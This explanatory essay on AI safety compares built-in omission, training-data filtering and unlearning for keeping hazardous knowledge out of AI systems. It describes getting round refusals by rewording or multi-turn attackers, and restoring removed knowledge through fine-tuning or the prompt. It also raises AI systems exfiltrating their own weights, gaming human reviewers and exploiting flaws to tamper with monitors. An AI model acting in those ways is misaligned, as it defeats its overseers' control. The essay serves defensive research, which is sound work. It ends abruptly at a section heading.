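# Leaving Hazardous Knowledge Out of AI Systems: Built-In Omission, Data Filtering and Unlearning Compared

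## Three ways to keep knowledge out of an AI system

Hazardous knowledge, in AI safety, means facts or skills that would materially help a person, or an AI system itself, to cause serious harm. Developers usually handle it by training a system to refuse certain requests. A more basic approach is to ensure that the system lacks the knowledge. Developers can attempt this by leaving the knowledge out when they design the system, keeping it out of the training data, or trying to remove it after training.

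Suppose a hospital laboratory wants an AI assistant for biology. The assistant should explain how a vaccine works, help a technician read a test result, and suggest why a cell culture died. It should also be no use to someone who wants to build a biological weapon. This is difficult because both kinds of help draw on the same science, and often on the same papers.

The earliest way to keep dangerous knowledge out of an AI assistant is omission by construction, in which engineers write the assistant's world model themselves and leave out the dangerous parts. A world model is the representation a system uses to predict what follows from events and actions. A hand-written model of how drugs interact, for example, contains nothing about how viruses spread unless somebody adds it. But the assistants most people use today run on neural networks, which learn from huge collections of text rather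 than being written by hand. For these, developers can use data filtering, which means removing selected documents, or selected pieces of text within them, before the network learns from them. After training, the remaining option is unlearning, which means changing the network so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, the knowledge in question.

Earlier decisions are harder to revise. A developer who filters too much or too little has to repeat the full training run to fix it, whereas anyone who has the trained network can apply unlearning, check the result and try again. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, also count it as a drawback of filtering that most end users have no say in what goes into the training data.

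### How a language model comes to hold knowledge

A neural network is a large set of simple processing units, arranged in layers and connected to each other. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight or parameter, and a modern language model has billions of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, describes how training sets these weights. In pretraining, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples. A language model guesses what text comes next, and when the guess is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make later guesses a little better. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of chips or more, and produces a base model.

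A network picks up knowledge as a by-product of learning to predict text. Learning facts about influenza, for example, helps it continue sentences about influenza. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey of unlearning methods, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, that knowledge in a language model is spread across many parameters and tangled with other knowledge. So an engineer can't remove a fact by deleting a line, as they could in a hand-written world model.

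Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller and more specific collection. A developer might fine-tune a base model on radiology images, examples of good answers, or examples of refusals. Fine-tuning changes the weights, as pretraining does, so it can also add facts, including ones the developer tried to keep out. It also takes much less compute than pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, which took about five days on 128 chips for one model. Trying to teach a finished model the missing biology took them about 17 hours on two chips. A recovery test uses this kind of further training to measure how much it takes to restore removed knowledge.

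A user can also supply knowledge without changing the weights. If the user pastes a paper into the prompt, or a search tool fetches one, the model can use it for the rest of the conversation. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models biology questions together with a paper abstract that contained the answer, and the models did well. No choice of training data prevents this. It matters less when the material is easy to find because, as they point out, a person with the same search tool could have read it directly. They also suggest that a company that runs its model on its own servers could use this to give only trusted users access to a library of sensitive material.

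How robust an omission must be depends on who controls the model's weights. A company that keeps the weights private can monitor what users ask, block accounts and patch mistakes. If the weights are open, anyone can download and change them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a document from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, calls such releases one-directional, because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but can never take them back. It also observes that the people who remove a safeguard need not be the ones who misuse the model, since one skilled team can fine-tune it and post the altered copy for ordinary users to download. Z.AI let vetted security partners evaluate its GLM-5.3 model before publishing the full weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*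 (2026) puts advanced open models only several months behind the best proprietary ones.

Tse and colleagues rank filtering among the most durable defences for open weights, arguing that "a capability that was never learned cannot be reactivated by a downstream user". That is true, but a user can still teach the model the capability from scratch. The practical benefit of filtering therefore depends on how much more effort it takes to teach a capability than to reactivate one.

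### Knowledge, refusal, skill and inclination

An assistant that gives no help with a weapon may lack the facts, or it may have them and refuse to state them. It may also have the facts but lack the skill to combine them into a workable plan. An assistant that acts on its own may have both the facts and the skill but no tendency to use them. These cases can be hard to tell apart from the outside.

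Refusal is a behaviour that developers train into a model that already has the knowledge, and users have found many ways round it, usually by rewording the request. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured knowledge and refusal separately in twelve commercial models, on chemistry and biology. It measured knowledge with a multiple-choice test and refusal with an automated attacker that pressed each model over many turns. A further test scored how usable the answers were when a model did comply. Models with about the same knowledge differed markedly in how well they resisted the attacker, so a refusal rate does not show what knowledge is in a model's weights. When the most resistant models did comply, their answers were no less usable than those of the others. Over 41 months of releases, knowledge rose in every family of models, while resistance diverged between families.

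Unlearning may remove a fact from a model or only stop the model from showing it. Shankar and colleagues found no method that leaves a model equivalent to one retrained without the unwanted material.

Skill is harder to assess, partly because some of it has to come from the user. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which novices carried out complex biological tasks in a physical laboratory. Participants in both arms rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Sterile technique, or judging by eye whether cells are healthy, may be easier to learn from a demonstration than from text. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, studied biology tasks done at a computer and found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices who had only the internet.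 They also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. A model's knowledge seems to help most with reading, planning and calculating, and less with work at the bench.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) explains that a system's propensity, or inclination, needs its own assessment because capability tests show what the system could do, while propensity affects how likely it is to do it. In *PropensityBench* (2025), a model's general ability was largely unrelated to its propensity for unsafe conduct, which supports assessing the two separately.

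Leaving knowledge out of an AI system probably does little to change how it is inclined to behave. O'Brien and colleagues compare their results in biology with two studies that filtered out toxic and otherwise harmful text. In those studies, safety-trained models built on the filtered data were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small share of the training documents, so removing those documents keeps the facts out of the model, whereas a model can be toxic without any precise knowledge, so filtering is less likely to prevent toxicity.

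### Misuse by people and unwanted conduct by the AI

Most work on restricting AI systems' knowledge aims to prevent human misuse. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. The other main worry is cybersecurity. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, an ability useful to both defenders and attackers.

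The other motive concerns what an AI system might do by itself. The same report uses "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. As of early 2026, according to the report, existing systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. Some knowledge could contribute to both kinds of harm. For example, Li and colleagues mention that developers privately test whether a model can hack well enough to copy its own weights out of the company's computers. A human intruder would want much the same knowledge.

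The two motives require an omission to withstand different threats, though. A human adversary with an open-weight model can collect data and fine-tune the missing knowledge back in. An AI system that pursues an unwanted goal may have no one to do this for it, and the concern is rather that it works out the missing knowledge from what it already has, or looks it up. Evidence gathered with misuse in mind therefore applies only partly to loss of control. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks that open release amplifies because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse, but they still set red lines for it.

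### The WMDP benchmark and its weaknesses

Experiments on real weapons knowledge would be dangerous to publish, so researchers use proxy knowledge, which is harmless but correlates with the hazardous kind. A widely used test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which Li and colleagues built for more than $200,000. The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 multiple-choice questions. *ICCU* (2026), a later paper on unlearning, breaks these down into 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

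Li and colleagues sort knowledge by colour. Green is general science that a model should keep, such as what mitochondria do. Red is directly dangerous material, such as instructions for a weapon. The questions test yellow knowledge, which falls between the two and is a precursor to red material, closely related to it, or a component of it. To check whether yellow knowledge is a good proxy for red, the team used 122 biology questions withheld as too sensitive. Two models scored about as well on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. The proxy seems to work, at least in biology and as far as multiple-choice questions can show.

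A high score is weak evidence that a model is dangerous. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, since a model may know the pieces but be unable to combine them in the right sequence. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, similarly cautions that the chemistry questions do not test whether a model would give hazardous help in conversation or could use its knowledge in a multi-step task. The questions also cover a good deal of benign specialist knowledge. *Token Buncher* (2025) gives the example of a question about methods for screening DNA orders, which is a defensive measure.

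Low scores are also hard to interpret because models can beat blind guessing without seeing the questions. Each question has four options, so blind guessing should score 25%. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part. They then gave three language models only the answer options, and the models scored between 50% and 55%. All three got the same 405 questions right, nearly a third of the biology part. A model that the team had trained on unfiltered text scored 73% on those 405 questions and 43% on the remaining 868.

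A model could therefore lose every relevant fact and still score 46%, if it had learned to prefer long answers. A score close to 25% may be a sign that a method has disrupted the model's handling of the topic, since a model that lacks the facts but has learned some patterns of exam questions should do better. O'Brien and colleagues responded by reporting results on the 868 harder questions, and on a second set of 1,076 where the model rates each answer separately, without seeing the others.

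### Durability, cost and inference leakage

The hospital's developer can learn little from a test score on the day of release. The developer needs to know how much further training, data and expertise it would take to bring the knowledge back. Li and colleagues concede that their unlearning method does not prevent relearning in open models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites an experiment in which filtering made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning as safeguards added after training did.

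Unlearning can also remove useful knowledge. In tests by Li and colleagues, their unlearning method largely preserved college biology, but it removed introductory virology, which a hospital laboratory needs, along with the knowledge used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge.

The remaining question is how much omitted knowledge a system can regain by reasoning or generalising from what its developers permitted (inference leakage). WMDP works as a proxy because harmless facts lie close to hazardous ones, and that closeness also makes leakage plausible. An assistant that has enough knowledge of virology, genetics and laboratory practice to be useful already has many of the premises that people first used to work out the missing facts.

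## Theoretical arguments about omitted facts and what can be inferred

The main theoretical objection to leaving a fact out of an AI system is inference leakage, in which a capable reasoner derives the missing fact from those that remain. Deleting a fact therefore works only if developers also delete enough of the premises that imply it, and those premises usually have other uses.

### A family tree with a missing fact

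Logicians call everything that follows from a set of facts the set's deductive closure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), a survey of formal methods for adding and removing beliefs, uses Cn(A) for the closure of a set A. The closure includes A itself, and adding a fact to A never removes anything from the closure.

Suppose a system holds these statements:

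- Ana is a parent of Ben.
- Ben is a parent of Chloe.
- Ben is a parent of Eli.
- A parent of someone's parent is that person's grandparent.

Its developers also wrote down that Ana is Chloe's grandparent, and now they want the system not to know this. If they delete only that line, the system can derive the fact again by applying the rule to Ana, Ben and Chloe, so they have to delete something else as well.

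| Also delete | Can the system still derive the fact? | What else goes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Nothing |
| Ana is a parent of Ben | No | That Ana is Eli's grandparent |
| Ben is a parent of Chloe | No | That Chloe and Eli share a parent |
| The grandparent rule | No | Every grandparent the system would have worked out, in any family |

The general method is called kernel contraction. A kernel is a set of statements that together imply the unwanted fact, but no longer do without any one of them. Developers have to remove at least one statement from every kernel. Here the written line about Ana and Chloe is a kernel by itself, and the two parent facts together with the rule are another.

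Kernels are easy to miss. Suppose someone adds that Ana is a parent of Dina, that Dina is Ben's full sister, and that full siblings have the same parents. The system can now derive that Ana is Ben's parent, so deleting the line that states this no longer hides anything. Deleting the line about Ben and Chloe still works, because both derivations use it.

Logicians also disagree about what happens when someone puts a deleted fact back. Under a principle called recovery, everything removed along with the fact returns too. Suppose the developers hid the fact that Ana is Chloe's grandparent by deleting the fact that Ana is Ben's parent, and a user then tells the system that Ana is Chloe's grandparent. Recovery would make the system hold again that Ana is Ben's parent. That seems wrong, since Ana could be the mother of Chloe's other parent. Recovery holds in the classic model of belief change,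 which treats a reasoner's beliefs as including everything that follows from them. It fails in models that store a base of written facts and derive the rest, and a hand-written world model looks more like these models.

Deductive closure describes a perfect reasoner, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls an unrealistic idealisation. A real system may hold all the premises and never combine them, and experiments are needed to find out how often trained models do combine them. But real reasoners also guess, and a good guess can recover a fact that no proof would. The argument also doesn't apply to facts that are independent of everything else in the system. If nobody recorded the name of Ana's dog, reasoning about her family won't reveal it. Some laboratory knowledge is probably like this, such as a setting that people found by trial and error and can't explain.

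### The inference problem in databases

Database designers faced the same difficulty decades before language models. A payroll database might withhold individual salaries but provide totals. If a user learns from two permitted queries that the four people in a department earn 200,000 between them and that the three nurses among them earn 150,000, the user can work out that the fourth person earns 50,000. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979), in *Secure Databases*, complained that even sophisticated protection mechanisms kept no history of what a user had already learned.

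Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues (1996), in *NCSC Technical Report*, surveyed this "inference problem" for the US National Computer Security Center. They describe several kinds of inference channel. In a deductive channel, the permitted data are enough to prove the secret. In an abductive channel, the user can complete the proof by making an extra assumption. In a probabilistic channel, the chance of a successful inference is higher than the designers will accept. This last kind is probably the most relevant to hazardous knowledge, since somebody who can narrow a hundred possibilities down to three has learned most of what they need.

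Many researchers simplified the problem by assuming that a user reasons only from what the database contains. Ashby and colleagues consider this unrealistic because an adversary also uses common sense and specialist knowledge. They add that the adversary's inference gives the same result whether or not the secret was ever in the database. Omission by construction therefore protects a fact from inference no better than deletion does.

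A designer who classifies everything that might support an inference can also do more harm than good, because the database becomes useless to staff who need the data for their jobs. For some object-oriented databases, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the permitted queries reveal a forbidden answer, so designers can't always check that their restrictions work. A cautious test will also reject some safe queries.

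The designers of a payroll database have to worry only about how well its users reason, because the database does no reasoning itself. A language model adds its own reasoning and a great deal of background knowledge to the user's.

### Knowledge that returns through the prompt

*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) applies the argument to language models. It divides knowledge into axioms, which are basic facts, and theorems, which a model can build from them. In its example, the axioms are ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops. The theorems define a cat as anything with an ear, an eye and a tail, a tiger as a big, striped cat, and a zebra as something big and striped that gallops.

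Suppose a developer wants a model that can't reason about tigers, and removes the concept perfectly. The developer keeps "big" and "striped" so that the model can still reason about zebras. A user can then describe a big, striped cat in the prompt, under any name, and ask questions about it. Shumailov and colleagues call this reintroduction of removed knowledge through the prompt "ununlearning". To stop it, the developer would have to remove "striped" as well, which would make the model worse at reasoning about zebras.

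This also applies to data filtering, since the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues could answer questions using an abstract in the prompt. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter what users ask and what the model answers, for as long as the model is in use. They expect this filtering to be imperfect too, partly because whether a query is harmful can depend on its context.

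It is a thought experiment, though, and much depends on what the user has to supply. A user can define a tiger in one line, but someone who can write out a long procedure in full hardly needs the model's help. The worrying cases are those where a short, easily found description lets the model do work the user couldn't do alone. Shumailov and colleagues report no measurements of how common these cases are, and they accept that models can't solve every task from a description.

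### Removing data and preventing an output

A model may produce something that its developers took out of the training data, even without clever prompting. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) distinguish two aims that people often confuse. Removal means that particular training data have no influence on a model's parameters, while suppression means that the model, or the software around it, doesn't output certain content. Achieving one does not guarantee the other.

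The paper's main example is Spiderman. A developer can delete every copyrighted picture of Spiderman that they find and retrain the model from scratch, which is the strictest form of removal. The new model may still draw something very like him, because it has learned about costumes, comics and human figures from other pictures. The removal technique does not determine how much the developer should delete. Deleting only the copyrighted pictures may leave in photographs of people in Spiderman costumes at Halloween. Deleting everything related to comic books, spiders, the human form and the colours red and blue would probably work, but would ruin the model for many other uses.

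This is a harder version of the family-tree problem. In the family tree, the developers knew exactly which fact they wanted to hide and could list the statements that implied it. No such list exists for "Spiderman" or "how to make a virus more dangerous". A developer can remove a particular paper, but has to guess which other documents teach the same idea.

Bogen and colleagues point out that a model may generate a phone number after the developer has removed every document that contained it, because the model has learned what phone numbers look like. A random number generator could also produce that number, and the output reveals very little unless the model also links the number to its owner. Their medical example is more worrying. A developer removes one person's records, and a user then gives the model that person's address and demographic details. The model infers something sensitive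 about the person's health from the records of similar people. This answer is informative, and removing the person's own records did nothing to prevent it.

Suppression has the drawback that a filter must recognise what it blocks. An output filter for Spiderman has probably been trained on pictures of Spiderman, so the overall system still contains the knowledge even if the main model lacks it. This may be acceptable for a company that keeps the filter on its own servers, but if it publishes the filter with an open-weight model, it may be giving out some of the knowledge it removed.

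### Epistemic exclusion

In the arguments so far, developers remove a fact and the system or its user derives it from other facts. A system that learns might also rebuild the missing part because doing so improves its predictions. In *Epistemic exclusion*, Yudkowsky (2015) discusses a hypothetical AI that doesn't model some part of reality, or models it only in a deliberately limited way. If the AI can modify itself, it must also not want to lift the restriction. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had investigated how to build such an AI.

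One of his examples is an AI that predicts everything in the world very well except what is in your basement. But the basement affects other things. A freezer down there, for instance, would raise the electricity bill. An AI optimized to predict the bill would tend to develop some internal quantity that rises and falls with the freezer's presence. This quantity might not count as a model of the basement under the developers' definition, but it would serve the same purpose.

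His other example is a mathematician who is excellent at everything but never knows or cares whether 333 is prime. The digits of 333 add up to 9, which shows that 9 divides it, so the mathematician would have to avoid this standard check whenever 333 came up. Multiplying 3 by (100 + 10 + 1) would also be a problem, because the answer is 333 and 3 is plainly a factor. The designer would have to interfere with ordinary arithmetic to keep the mathematician from learning this one fact.

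Yudkowsky then partly answers his own objection. People who want an exclusion usually have a practical reason for it, which an imperfect exclusion may satisfy. They may not need both perfect prediction of everything else and total ignorance of the excluded part. This seems right, and it weakens the argument considerably. A hospital assistant that could recover a dangerous method only after months of expert effort would be much safer than one that could recite it. We can't determine from the mathematical examples how much effort a particular omission would add.

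### Leaving out models of human minds

The best-developed proposals of this kind would keep an AI from understanding people. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in a wiki on AI alignment, describes an AI that carries out limited tasks and can't model minds in more detail than an approved class of models allows. It might know that people stop at red lights without representing why. The hope is that such a system would be bad at manipulating its programmers. It would also be less likely to simulate a person in so much detail that the simulation could suffer.

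To build an AI that does not model humans, engineers would need a reliable way to tell whenever it was modelling a human or something that humans affect. The second part is very demanding, since humans affect traffic, prices and most other things that an AI might have to predict. Arbital contrasts this with a ban on modelling distant alien civilisations. Leaving aliens out should do little damage to the rest of the AI's picture of the world, because nobody has seen any and few other things in that picture depend on them.

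A commenter on the same page doubts that anyone would accept such a large loss of ability for the sake of safety. The commenter also finds it hard to imagine an AI that is under control until it starts thinking about people, and argues that a system so close to misbehaving already has something badly wrong with it, which will probably surface in some other way.

Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) give a different reason for the omission in *Thoughts on Human Models*, arguing that it makes an AI's work easier to check. Suppose an AI designs a transit system for a new city and the plan looks good to human reviewers. If the AI has a detailed model of what people approve of, the plan may look good because the AI optimised it to look good. If the AI has no such model, the reviewers' approval is better evidence that the plan is good.

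Proponents of keeping an AI ignorant of people acknowledge several difficulties. A transit system serves people, so a task involving one is hard to state without telling the AI about them. Abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever designed them. It is also unclear how to tell a system what people want if it can't represent people. Another objection is that human oversight of an AI's reasoning gives the AI a reason to learn about its overseers, so a developer who insists on ignorance of people may have to give up some oversight.

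A related proposal, STEM AI, would train a system only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use tools that inspect its internal workings to check that it reasons about nothing else. It might solve valuable problems in areas such as protein folding. But it might also build further models that do reason about the outside world, and it couldn't help with research on making AI systems safe for people. What to leave out depends heavily on the threat, since a developer worried about weapons would remove the biology and chemistry that STEM AI keeps. A hospital assistant would also need the knowledge of people that STEM AI leaves out.

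### Agents and the world models they must learn

Yudkowsky's basement suggests that a capable system will rebuild what its designers left out. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a relevant theorem in *General agents contain world models*. In their setting, an environment moves between states, and each action gives every possible next state some probability P. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, given its goal and what has happened so far. They ask how much the policy alone reveals about these probabilities.

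The theorem has several conditions. The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other, and the probabilities never change. The agent observes the full state, and its policy involves no randomness. It also has to be competent at a wide range of goals, each a sequence of up to n sub-goals or a choice between such sequences. For every one, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. If n is greater than 1, the policy then determines an estimate of each probability P, with an error of at most

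$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If an outcome follows an action half the time and an agent is at least 90% as successful as the best possible one, the error is at most about 0.11 when the agent can handle goals with 51 sub-goals. It is at most about 0.05 when the agent can handle goals with 201.

The proof relies on giving the agent a choice. Richens and colleagues use the example of a repair robot that can either fix a machine or fetch an engineer. A competent robot chooses the option more likely to succeed, so its choice reveals something about the odds, and its choices across enough well-chosen goals can be used to estimate the probabilities closely. The researchers also tested the method in a small simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the competence condition, but the method still recovered the probabilities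 with a low average error. The error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Engineers might give an agent an explicit world model that contains nothing about people, then train the agent until it can achieve almost any long sequence of goals in a place full of people. If that place meets the theorem's conditions, the agent's policy must encode how the people respond to its actions. Inspecting the explicit model would not reveal this. The same applies to safety proposals that use a formal world model to check an agent's plans, since the agent may have learned more than the formal model contains.

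The theorem doesn't rule out omission. It doesn't cover an agent that does badly at every goal involving people, and such an agent may have no information about them. It also doesn't cover an agent that optimizes only for the immediate result of its next action. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect agent of this kind may have a policy that reveals nothing about the probabilities. The theorem's guarantee is also weak for rare events. For an outcome with a probability of one in a thousand, the agent with 51 sub-goals has an error bound of about 0.007, nearly seven times the probability, so it could treat the outcome as impossible.

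Richens and colleagues also leave open what happens when an agent sees only part of its environment, as any real agent does. They prove only that the policy encodes the probabilities, not that the agent uses them to plan or could state them if asked. The theorem gives the hospital's developer a reason to distrust an assistant that supposedly lacks some knowledge but performs well at long tasks that require it. It gives no estimate of how much virology an assistant needs to explain a vaccine.

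## Hand-built and curated world models in practice

Engineers have written world models by hand since the 1960s, so built-in omission has a longer record than data filtering or unlearning. Putting enough knowledge into such a model has proved much harder than leaving knowledge out, which takes no effort.

### A small planning domain

Suppose a robot in the hospital laboratory carries samples between a store, a workbench and a fridge. It relies on a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the current situation to a goal. The engineers give the planner a fixed vocabulary:

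- **Objects:** one robot, samples A and B, and the three places.
- **Possible facts:** the robot is at a place, a sample is at a place, or the robot is holding a sample.
- **Actions:** move to another place, pick up a sample, or put one down.

Each action has conditions and effects. The robot can pick up sample A only if both are at the same place and its gripper is empty. Afterwards the robot is holding A, and A is no longer at that place. If the robot and sample A start in the store and the goal is to have A in the fridge, the planner finds a three-step plan: pick up A, move to the fridge, put A down.

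This model can describe exactly 45 situations. Each of the two samples can lie in any of three places, which gives nine combinations, or the robot can hold either sample while the other lies in any of the three places, which adds six. The robot itself can be at any of the three places, so the total is 3 × 15 = 45. None of these situations includes a spilled sample or an infected technician. The planner can never find a plan to spill a sample on purpose, however long it searches, because no action in the model has that effect.

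The engineers must also decide how the planner treats facts that nobody stated. Simple planners usually make the closed-world assumption, which treats any statement as false if it isn't listed and doesn't follow from the list. This makes the list much shorter, because engineers who list sample A as being in the store don't have to add that it isn't in the fridge. A system with an open-world assumption would treat such unstated facts as unknown.

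The assumption is risky when the list has gaps. Suppose the engineers add the property "infectious" to the vocabulary and record it for sample B, but forget to record it for sample A. The planner treats A as harmless and may leave it on the open workbench. Leaving a harm out of the vocabulary altogether stops the planner from aiming at it, but also from avoiding it. If the vocabulary doesn't cover contamination, for example, the planner will put the two samples in the same fridge whenever the goal requires it, even if they contaminate each other there.

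Learned models can have similar gaps. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys models that networks learn for a particular task, such as MuZero, which plans without reconstructing what it observes. Such a model keeps the information that helps it earn rewards, so it may drop a detail that determines which action is safe if that detail doesn't appear to affect the reward.

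### Expert systems and Cyc

In the 1970s and 1980s, companies and universities built expert systems, which stored specialists' knowledge as hand-written if-then rules. MYCIN, from Stanford University, used several hundred rules to recommend antibiotics for serious infections. In a 1979 evaluation on ten meningitis cases, outside specialists rated 65% of its treatments acceptable, compared with at most 62.5% for any of the five Stanford faculty members tested.

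MYCIN did well only inside its vocabulary. The computer scientist John McCarthy pointed out in 1984 that the system had concepts for bacteria, symptoms, tests and drugs, but none for doctors, hospitals or death. For a patient with cholera it would recommend two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else, although the patient would probably die of diarrhoea long before the treatment ended. A doctor would notice the gap and treat the fluid loss. People call expert systems brittle because their advice can become dangerous just outside the area their rules cover, and nothing in the output warns the user.

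Maintenance was another burden. Digital Equipment Corporation used a system called XCON to check and complete orders for its computers. It grew from fewer than 1,000 rules in 1980 to more than 10,000 by the end of the decade, and staff had to keep rewriting them because the products kept changing.

Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 to supply the common sense that expert systems lacked. His team wrote down facts too obvious to appear in textbooks. By 2017, after more than 1,000 person-years of work, Cyc held about 1.5 million terms and 24.5 million rules and assertions. A well-known anecdote shows why it needed so many. Cyc contained the facts that people have no electrical parts and that a man called Fred was shaving with an electric razor, and the program output a question about whether Fred was still a person while he was shaving. Lenat had hoped that Cyc would eventually hold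 enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading, but people were still entering knowledge by hand decades later.

None of these projects set out to omit hazardous knowledge, so they provide little evidence about how durable such an omission would be. They are better evidence of how hard it is to build a useful assistant by hand. An assistant that can suggest why a cell culture died needs biology, laboratory practice and a good deal of common sense, and nobody has managed to write all that by hand. An engineer can read every rule of the laboratory robot, and this transparency makes omission attractive. A large hand-built model loses some of it, because nobody can read 24.5 million assertions and work out everything that follows from them.

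### The Guaranteed Safe AI framework

More recent proposals use formal world models to check an AI system rather than to replace it, so the system itself can be a neural network that nobody understands. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of such approaches with three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the outside world. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

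For a self-driving car, the world model would cover the car's other components, the people and objects around it, the road layout and the weather. The specification would be a rulebook in which some rules take priority over others. While the car drives, monitors would check whether the model's assumptions still held, and a simpler backup system would take over if they didn't.

Dalrymple and colleagues sort world models into six levels, according to how much safety each would provide if developers managed to build it.

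| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the code |
| 1 | A trained simulator that works as a black box |
| 2 | A learned system that generates causal models, which developers test by checking whether it gives enough credence to models made by people |
| 3 | Causal models, possibly machine-made, that human experts have fully audited |
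| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world |

The scale measures how much people can trust a model, and a model at a high level may contain a lot of hazardous knowledge. Dalrymple and colleagues put hand-written models at Level 4 or 5. This seems generous, since nobody has derived an epidemic simulator from the laws of physics, and Level 5 by definition has no world model.

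Dalrymple and colleagues report that manual modelling has worked where engineers know or control the environment, as with controllers for aircraft and self-driving cars. Scientists also write simulators of epidemics and particle physics by hand. But Dalrymple and colleagues think a fully manual model may never be accurate enough for AI systems that deal directly with human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems.

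People are a particular problem because an accurate model of human behaviour would amount to a very general AI. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model could instead list a range of things a person might do, without predicting which, and that the verifier could check that the AI is safe in every case. A model of a road junction, for example, might allow a pedestrian to stop, walk or run. This needs much less knowledge of people, but the verifier can approve fewer useful actions as the range widens.

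A guarantee can also survive some error in the model. Suppose a policy provably meets its specification for n steps, and the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. The policy then meets the specification in the real world with a probability of at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

With an error rate of one in a thousand, this is about 90% after 100 steps but only 37% after 1,000.

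Some critics doubt that anyone could model the world well enough for this to work. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that an AI can only be very dangerous if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which requires the world to be predictable enough to model. Even if that's true, people may not be able to write or audit such a model, because the dangerous AI's own model might be as opaque as any other neural network.

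### What the checker has to know

Under the framework's definition, the world model should cover every potential effect of the AI that matters to the safety specification. This can conflict with omission, because the checker may need knowledge that the agent should lack.

One of the framework's examples is a system that decides which DNA sequences a laboratory may synthesise. It should reject sequences that could help someone produce a pathogen and accept those that are useful for health. Its world model would describe the relationship between molecular structures and disease, and an accurate model of that relationship is plainly hazardous knowledge. Dalrymple and colleagues also note that physics alone can't determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells. Developers would therefore have to add those facts to the model.

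As with an output filter, the system as a whole still contains the hazardous knowledge. A component that only accepts or rejects sequences is easier to guard than an assistant that talks to anyone. But someone who submits many sequences and sees which ones are rejected still learns something about what is dangerous, much as a user of the payroll database learns a salary from permitted totals.

Gabin, who co-wrote an explainer of Dalrymple's plan, thought the formal models probably shouldn't be public, though he acknowledged that secrecy would make it harder to coordinate internationally and to invite many researchers to help. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) divided the work by risk. The modelling tools would be open source, while the machine-learning work would be done in a secure environment because success would make AI misuse considerably easier.

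A reader of the explainer raised a related objection about software. Suppose people want only a screen that reliably shows which program a computer is running. An AI might tamper with the display by exploiting a zero-day, a flaw still unknown to the software's makers. The reader asked whether the world model would have to contain every zero-day, or whether engineers would have to formally verify all the software and hardware, which could be very expensive.

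One reply was that a crude but cautious model might be enough. During training, the checker would reject and penalise any action unless it was confident that the action didn't exploit a flaw, so the AI would learn to prefer simple actions that are easy to verify. The person who replied conceded that nobody knows how much useful work an AI could still do under this rule. Another critic argued that caution doesn't help much, because a checker that can't tell an exploit from ordinary code has to block all code, and telling them apart may take nearly as much intelligence as the AI itself has.

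Defenders of the plan responded that many useful guarantees need only a narrow model. Cryptographers can prove that a protocol is secure under stated assumptions without predicting what its users will do. Developers might similarly prove that an AI never communicates outside an approved channel.

A cautious checker needs less hazardous knowledge, because it can classify an action as safe without a model of every danger. A DNA checker that approved only sequences on a list of harmless ones would contain little hazardous knowledge, but it would also reject most new research, including much of what a hospital laboratory might want to do.

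### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

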